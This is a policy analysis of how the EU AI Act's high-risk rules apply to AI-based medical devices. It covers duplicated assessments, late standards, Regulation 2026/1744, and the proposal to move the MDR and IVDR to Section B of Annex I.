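Time limits could help the nodule company plan its launch, but the Commission wrote them for assessments under the MDR and IVDR. Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the same assessment, so the limits arguably apply to the AI checks as well. A notified body would then have to examine training data, logs and human oversight in the time allowed for the device alone. It might demand a more complete file before accepting an application, which would move some of the waiting to a stage with no time limit.

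### Why missing standards make assessments longer

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives a presumption of compliance once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Manufacturers do not have to use one, but doing so avoids many disputes. If the nodule company follows a cited standard on data quality, the notified body checks whether it did so. Without the standard, the company has to devise and defend its own method for showing that its scans are "sufficiently representative". The notified body then has to decide whether the method is good enough before checking whether the company applied it properly, and a second notified body may decide differently.

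In October 2025, the European standards organisations opened public comment on prEN 18286, a draft standard on the quality management procedures that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Device makers commonly build their quality systems on ISO 13485, which was not written with the AI Act in mind. They could use a version of the new standard cited in the Official Journal to see what to add, but following the draft gives them no presumption of conformity.

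When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they gave the late arrival of standards as one reason. Team-NB had predicted two months earlier that the delay would make assessments more complex. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. These would be particularly useful for medical devices, but under recital 21 they should build on standards already cited under each law. The joint standards therefore have to come after the AI standards, and the legislators set no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

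### Repeated paperwork and new checks

MedTech Europe cites pathology software and glucose monitors as examples of double regulation. They are useful examples because the rules overlap more for one than for the other.

For the tissue software, a pathology product, one well-designed study can supply the accuracy evidence for both laws, as with the nodule program. Writing it up twice would be a waste. The new part is checking where the training slides came from. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a model trained on slides from two hospitals may do badly at a third. A performance study could miss this if its own hospitals used similar equipment. This check is therefore a separate safety measure, and it may reveal a weakness before a patient is harmed.

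A glucose monitor that converts a sensor signal into a reading by a fixed formula is probably not an AI system. If it uses a learned model to predict low blood sugar during the night and needs a notified body, the AI Act applies. The MDR already covers the accuracy of the readings, the alarms and how easily patients can use them. The AI Act adds automatic logging and checks on the training data. Its rules on human oversight add less than they would in a hospital, because the definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody at home has a legal duty to supervise the system. The manufacturer must address oversight through design and instructions, much as it does under the MDR. MedTech Europe's complaint is stronger for these monitors than for pathology.

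Flora Giorgio, a European Commission official, disagrees with industry and has argued that the MDR does not cover human oversight, data integrity or bias. She is right about human oversight, but her claim about bias is too broad. A clinical study that included too few women could fail under the MDR, although the same gap in the training data might go unnoticed.

The 2026 amendment is also not fully consistent about duplication. Recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, but the Commission's planned delegated acts on equivalent protection would be unnecessary if there were no duplication. If drafted carefully, those acts could remove the need for a second accuracy report on the tissue software while keeping the examination of its training slides.

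Notified bodies have argued for keeping that examination. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification group that includes a notified body, objected when a version of the amendment dropped the provisions allowing notified bodies to assess training, validation and test datasets, and asked the legislators to restore them. The final Article 43(3) includes them. BSI has a commercial interest because manufacturers pay for the assessments. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, opposes exempting devices from the AI Act, and its members have the same commercial interest.

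Team-NB's interests are more mixed. Its members would earn fees from AI assessments, but they would also have to pay for a new designation and hire staff who understand machine learning. Warning about bottlenecks helps them argue for an easy designation procedure. BVMed, which wanted at least 24 more months, represents companies that would pay the fees and could sell new devices during the delay without meeting the high-risk requirements, as do MedTech Europe and COCIR.

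No party to this dispute has a reliable estimate of what double compliance costs. COCIR's prediction was not backed by a calculation, and it predates both the final AI Act and the rule allowing one set of documentation. Even the existing cost of device assessment is uncertain. In Regulation 2026/977, the Commission found that notified bodies' quotations differed so much that manufacturers could not reliably estimate the services and costs. A useful estimate would compare the same device with and without the AI requirements, and separate the hours spent rewriting existing evidence from those spent collecting new evidence. The standardised quotations should make it easier to compare notified bodies' fees with and without the AI requirements, but they will not include the manufacturer's own staff time, which is probably a large part of the total cost.

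Taking medical devices out of the directly applicable rules would not necessarily save much of that time. Team-NB pointed out that moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B of Annex I would have transferred the AI requirements into the device laws' own safety and performance requirements. The nodule company would still have to document its training scans, but under one law.

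## The attempt to take medical devices out of the high-risk rules, November 2025 to December 2026

Between November 2025 and December 2026, the EU institutions twice considered moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The first attempt came during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI and failed in May 2026. The second is part of a revision of the MDR and IVDR. The European Parliament's health committee approved its version of that revision on 3 December 2026, but the revision is not yet law.

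### What Section B would change

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. For high-risk AI in products under Section B, Article 2(2) switches off almost the whole Act. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, only these provisions still apply:

- Article 6(1), the two-part test, so the product is still called high-risk.
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions.
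- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws or deal with transition and review.

The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new AI systems, apply only once the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

None of these provisions would require the nodule company to examine its training scans for bias or build in automatic logs. For sectors already in Section B, such as aviation and cars, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts secondary rules under the sector's own law. This is weaker than applying the requirements directly, and the Act sets no deadline for it.

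| For the nodule program | Section A (current law) | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Applies | Applies |
| High-risk label | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act rules on data, logs and human oversight | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Apply only if device law or later Commission acts include them |
| Notified body | Needs authorisation for devices and for AI | Needs authorisation for devices |
| Hospital's duties as deployer | Apply | Do not apply |
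| Fines under the AI Act | Possible | Not possible |

The hospital's duties would be the hardest to replace, because the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and leaves most rules on how hospitals use devices to the member states. The Commission could add a rule on training data to device law fairly naturally, but a rule requiring hospitals to assign trained staff to oversee the program would fit much less well.

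Article 2(2) also has a side effect that the legislators can hardly want. It covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so on a literal reading it would exempt the nodule program from the AI Act's bans and transparency duties but not the class I speech app. If both included a chatbot, only the maker of the speech app would have to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine.

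### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, largely to give companies more time while standards were late. It left medical devices in Section A.

The European Parliament went much further on 26 March 2026. According to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN, Amendment 44 removed Section A and moved its contents to Section B. This would have covered toys and lifts as well as medical devices. Parliament also wanted fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

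Campaigners and industry described this amendment in almost opposite ways. Shortly before the vote, *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the non-profit Health Action International, warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but "would no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". After the vote, MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* praised Parliament for neither deleting nor weakening the requirements. The trade body said the safeguards of human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging "remain intact", with device notified bodies checking them under the MDR and IVDR.

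Health Action International described the immediate legal effect more accurately. Under Article 2(2), those safeguards would have applied to devices only once device law included them, and the 2017 regulations contain no general rules on training data or automatic logs. MedTech Europe was describing the system that would exist if the EU later added the missing safeguards to device law.

The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep devices in Section A. Talks on 28 April ended without agreement, but negotiators reached a deal on 6 to 7 May. MedTech Europe acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed and called the MDR and IVDR revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) also predicted that the revision would become the main forum for the dispute.

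Parliament approved the deal in plenary on 16 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the June text replaces the March amendments, though some accounts still give the March vote as Parliament's position on the Omnibus. The deal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed for devices

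The high-risk rules for medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, one year later than the 2024 Act originally set for products under Annex I (2 August 2027). MedTech Europe described the postponement as running from 2 August 2026, which was the original date for the Annex III uses.

The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a component now performs a safety function when the provider intends it to prevent or reduce harm to people or property. A machine-learning alarm in a ventilator clearly has that purpose. A model that predicts when the ventilator's filter will need replacing might not, though it would still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger a patient. The change does not affect the nodule program, which is itself a device.

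The change that could matter most to device makers is the Commission's power to limit duplicated requirements. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, which include the rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and quality systems. For each limit, the Commission must show that a Section A law gives at least equivalent protection on the same point, specify which systems and requirements are covered, and keep the AI Act's overall level of protection from falling.

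For the nodule program, the Commission could probably limit parts of the risk-management rules, which resemble the MDR's. It would struggle to justify removing the checks on training data. The Commission cannot limit the hospital's duties, because its power does not cover Article 26, which contains them.

Article 2(13) applies only to laws in Section A. The Commission must adopt delegated acts under it by 2 August 2027. If the device revision then moves the MDR and IVDR to Section B, the parts of those acts written for medical devices will lose their purpose, along with any work officials do over the next few months to compare the two sets of requirements.

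Machinery makers did better than device makers. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have amended the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation. The final law also amends the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), so that AI requirements for machines come through machinery law. Device makers can fairly ask why a surgical robot should face two sets of rules when an industrial robot faces one. But the Machinery Regulation gave lawmakers something to build on because it already covers some safety components that use machine learning, whereas the MDR and IVDR do not mention AI.

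### The revision of the MDR and IVDR

The Commission proposed the second law, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025, less than a month after the Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) summarises the proposal's purpose as reducing the regulatory burden on manufacturers. Most of the proposal concerns ordinary device regulation, such as certificates, audits and expert panels.

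Article 4 of the proposal would amend Annex I of the AI Act. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) explained that most of the AI Act would then no longer apply to devices that are AI systems or contain them as safety components. These devices would no longer have to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which cover data, logs and oversight. The Commission could instead set AI requirements for devices through delegated and implementing acts.

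Before 2024, COCIR asked for devices to be moved to Section B and for the missing AI requirements to be written into the MDR and IVDR at the same time. The Commission's proposal would move the devices but leave the requirements for later.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because, according to the Council of the EU's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the key features of the existing legislation would not change. That is a reasonable description of the effect on the device laws but a poor one of the effect on the AI Act, since the proposal would remove nearly all of the Act's obligations for one of the largest groups of high-risk products. The Commission did publish an analysis of cost savings, but it does not cover the proposal's possible drawbacks.

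### Lower classes under Rule 11

The revision could also take software out of the high-risk category without changing Annex I. TMF (2026), a German association for medical research networks, noted that the Commission wants to change Rule 11 so that more software falls into a lower risk class. Under the second condition in Article 6(1), a lower class affects the software's status under the AI Act only if the software no longer needs a notified body.

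A move from class IIb to IIa would therefore leave the nodule program high-risk. An app that uses a learned model to choose exercises for mild back pain is probably class IIa today, since it informs a treatment decision. If the new rule put it in class I, its maker could certify it without a notified body, and it would no longer be high-risk. So the Rule 11 change would reduce the number of high-risk devices even if the Council again kept devices in Section A.

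That may be sensible for the back-pain app, since a notified body's time is better spent on the nodule program. But a single change of class would remove both the outside check of the device and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Legislators debating Rule 11 as a question of device law could easily miss the second effect.

The Council of the EU says the revision would also make notified bodies' involvement more proportionate to risk. Fewer audits would not change a product's status under the AI Act, but if a type of device no longer needed a notified body at all, AI in those devices would no longer be classed as high-risk.

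### The arguments over one framework

MedTech Europe mainly argues that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so one set of rules should cover it. If the nodule program misses a tumour because its training scans all came from one make of scanner, a faulty medical device has harmed the patient, whatever caused the fault. MedTech Europe adds that a "separate conformity pathway" for the AI would duplicate the device assessment without making patients meaningfully safer.

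But the AI Act does not create such a pathway for devices, because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the device assessment. MedTech Europe would have a better case if it focused on where the two laws still differ, such as the two tests for every update and the extra authorisation for notified bodies. Moving devices to Section B would remove both problems, although somebody would still have to make sure the assessors understood machine learning.

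The Commission wants a single framework partly because the device system is already under strain. It found in its evaluation of the MDR and IVDR that shortcomings in the two laws affect the availability of devices and hinder innovation, and that small manufacturers are particularly exposed. These findings are a good reason for caution about adding work, but they are not evidence that the AI Act causes the problem, because the Commission carried out the evaluation in 2024 and 2025, years before the high-risk rules were due to apply to any device.

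Opponents object mainly to leaving the safeguards to later acts. The TÜV-Verband, the TIC Council (a trade association for testing and certification companies), Health Action International and Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, all make this objection. The testing companies have a commercial interest, but the objection is valid regardless.

Its strength is what happens if the Commission is late. Under Article 2(13), the AI Act's requirements apply in full until the Commission limits them, so a delay leaves too many checks in place, whereas under Section B they do not apply until the Commission adds them, so a delay leaves patients with too few. A delay is quite likely, given how late the AI standards and the Commission's guidelines have been.

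Supporters of the move can reply that the MDR and IVDR would still apply, so the nodule company would still need clinical evidence and a notified body's certificate. Health Action International's warning of a serious gap is therefore too strong if readers take it to mean that nobody would check these products. Supporters can also point out that the high-risk rules do not apply to devices until August 2028. If the Commission wrote replacements before then, patients would never lose a protection already in force. But Section B does not require the Commission to finish by that date.

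The EU treaties also limit delegated acts to supplementing or amending the non-essential elements of a law. It is debatable whether a duty to examine training data for bias, or to protect fundamental rights, is non-essential in a law about the safety of medical devices. If it is essential, Parliament and the Council themselves have to write it into the MDR and IVDR. Doing so would answer much of the criticism from both sides, since manufacturers would have one framework and the safeguards would not depend on a later decision.

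### The Council and the health committee

The member states had not agreed on a position by June 2026. In its progress report, the Council of the EU recorded that "several delegations" supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices and creating a single framework. A month earlier, the Council had insisted on Section A in the Omnibus talks. The contrast may be partly because different officials handle the two files, and health ministries tend to hear more from device makers than digital ministries do.

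Some delegations wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. In the same report, delegations questioned several of the powers that would let the Commission amend definitions, annexes and requirements by delegated act, and those powers were under legal review. The Council would have difficulty holding both positions. If it moves devices to Section B and then reduces the Commission's powers, it will need to put more of the AI requirements into the law itself.

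Health ministers took note of the report and passed the file to the Irish Presidency, which began in July. Ireland promised to move quickly, according to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*.

In Parliament, the health committee is responsible for the revision. Its rapporteur, the member who leads the work, is Oliver Schenk, a German Christian Democrat. The internal market committee, which shared responsibility for the Omnibus with the civil liberties committee, gives an opinion. With a different committee in the lead, the second attempt will probably give more attention to the supply of devices and less to fundamental rights.

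The health committee debated the proposal in July and adopted its position on 3 December. It kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks.

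Together, these accounts make it likely that the committee kept the move to Section B. They do not show whether the committee also added AI requirements to the MDR and IVDR, which would greatly change the move's effect on patients.

The committee's vote does not change the law or bind the full Parliament. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote in December, which is consistent with the committee's decision. In June, Parliament was aiming to adopt its position in early 2027. It must then agree a final text with the Council. That text would have to take effect before 2 August 2028 for medical devices to avoid the high-risk rules entirely. If it took effect later, the nodule company might have to comply with the AI Act for a few months before most of those obligations disappeared.
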